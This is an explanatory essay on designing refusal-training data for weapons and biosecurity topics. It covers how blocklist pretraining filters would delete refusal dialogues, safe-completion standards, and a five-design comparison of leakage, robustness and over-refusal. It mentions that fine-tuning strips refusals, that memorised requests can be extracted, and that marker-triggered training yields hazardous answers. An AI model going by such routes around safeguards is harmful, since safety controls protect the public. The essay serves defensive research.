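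When a model lacks weapons knowledge, a truthful "I don't know" is not always the best reply. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer from retrieved documents, and distinguishes refusals on safety grounds from replies that the documents lack the information. The two can be hard to tell apart. When asked about making nuclear fallout worse, a Gemma 3 model apologised and said the documents it had received didn't cover the subject. Such a reply may prompt the user to look for a better document. A refusal demonstration can teach the model to decline because of the request's purpose, which is still a reason to decline if the user provides that document.

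Existing research offers little guidance on teaching this for weapons. Son and colleagues used 213 matched sets to compare ignorance with safety refusals, but only six concerned physical harm or weapons.

The demonstration can be a limited answer instead of a flat refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a general answer without operational detail. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, it made answers to dual-use requests in the "illicit" category notably safer and increased helpfulness across categories. AILuminate's standard similarly allows a response to describe these weapons and repeat common knowledge, but not to help anyone create one. It treats combining public facts into a plan of action as going beyond common knowledge. Demonstrations written to this standard would give students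 and journalists an answer where a blanket refusal would not.

The arguments for including weapons categories apply even to general requests, while the danger of leaks comes mostly from detailed ones, so the balance favours including them in some form. For the most dangerous topics, Marshall and colleagues recommend both removing the material from pretraining data and training models to refuse requests about it. A developer that does both has to keep one safeguard from interfering with the other.

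### A refusal that the filter would delete

Suppose a builder writes a short dialogue for the pretraining data in which a student asks for bioinformatics help to make coronaviruses more dangerous. The assistant declines, says the result could harm many people, and offers to explain how vaccines work, so the dialogue contains nothing that would help an attacker.

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* deletes any document with two or more terms from its blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of 100 of those terms, which includes both "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". The dialogue contains both, so the filter would delete it. This is an inference from the published rule, not an experimental result. If the filter also used its classifier, it would keep the dialogue only if the classifier's estimated probability of proxy knowledge were about 1% or less.

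The filter would remove the most technical dialogues, and the loss would be easy to miss. If 4,000 of a builder's 10,000 dialogues contained two listed terms, the model would train on the other 6,000. It would learn to refuse crude requests but see few refusals of requests in scientific language. The filter would also remove many of the harmless counterparts that help teach the model where to stop refusing. "Inactivated vaccine" and "viral evolution" are also in the printed sample, so the filter would delete an ordinary answer that used both phrases.

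A builder can avoid this in at least three ways:

- **Exempt the dialogues.** The pipeline can skip documents from a labelled source. This keeps technical wording, but someone has to review the dialogues by hand, since the filter no longer checks them.
- **Add them after filtering.** This has the same effect and needs no exception in the filter. The builder has to mix the dialogues back in at the right stage and repeat the step whenever the filtered data change.
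- **Write them without technical terms.** These dialogues pass the filter and leak almost nothing, but the model gets no practice at refusing requests in specialist language.

The last option may work better than it appears if unfamiliar terms lead the model to refuse. But Rathi and Radford saw signs of that only after token filtering, not after the document filtering that *Deep Ignorance* uses. For pretraining, the safest choice seems to be to filter first, then add general dialogues and harmless questions that use the scientific vocabulary. A builder who needs detailed requests can save them for post-training, where the request can be excluded from the loss and far fewer people need to handle the data.

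### Five designs

No experiment has compared these designs directly, so the table contains judgements based on the evidence for each one. Nearly all of that evidence comes from proxy knowledge or general harmful requests.

| Design | Leakage | Robustness | Over-refusal | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the category | None from the dataset | Poor, since refusals of other harms may not carry over | Lowest | Hosted only, with strong classifiers |
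| General requests without technical content | Very low | Moderate against plain requests, poor against technical ones or fine-tuning | Low if the data include neighbouring science | Hosted or open, but not sufficient alone for open |
| Detailed requests under restricted access | High if the dataset escapes | Better coverage of specialist wording, but fine-tuning still removes it | High without matched harmless requests | Mainly hosted |
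| Refusals only in post-training | Depends on the detail in the requests | Poor against even harmless fine-tuning | Varies, but cheap to correct | Hosted |
| Marked hazardous text | Highest, since the data include hazardous answers | Good only while the developer controls the marker | Lower than ordinary refusal training in tests | Hosted only |

Some of the designs can be combined. Post-training is one stage at which to teach refusals, and it can use either general or detailed requests. A developer could put refusals of general requests in the pretraining data and keep a restricted set of refusals of detailed requests for post-training, with harmless counterparts in both.

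For a hosted model, that combination has a clear advantage over marked hazardous text. Someone who steals the refusal dataset gets a list of dangerous questions. Someone who steals the data for Token Inoculation also gets the answers, and if they steal the model, they get one trained to produce those answers after a marker. Token Inoculation's better selectivity might justify this risk for proxy knowledge, where a leak does little damage, but the risk is much harder to justify for the narrow set of topics that Marshall and colleagues want removed altogether.

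In an open-weight model, refusal training on detailed weapons requests offers too little protection to justify its risk. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and people with the parameters may be able to extract some of the requests the model memorised. There is a modest case for including general refusals, which have few drawbacks and still help with ordinary users and accidental misuse, but they don't compensate for hazardous knowledge left in the parameters.
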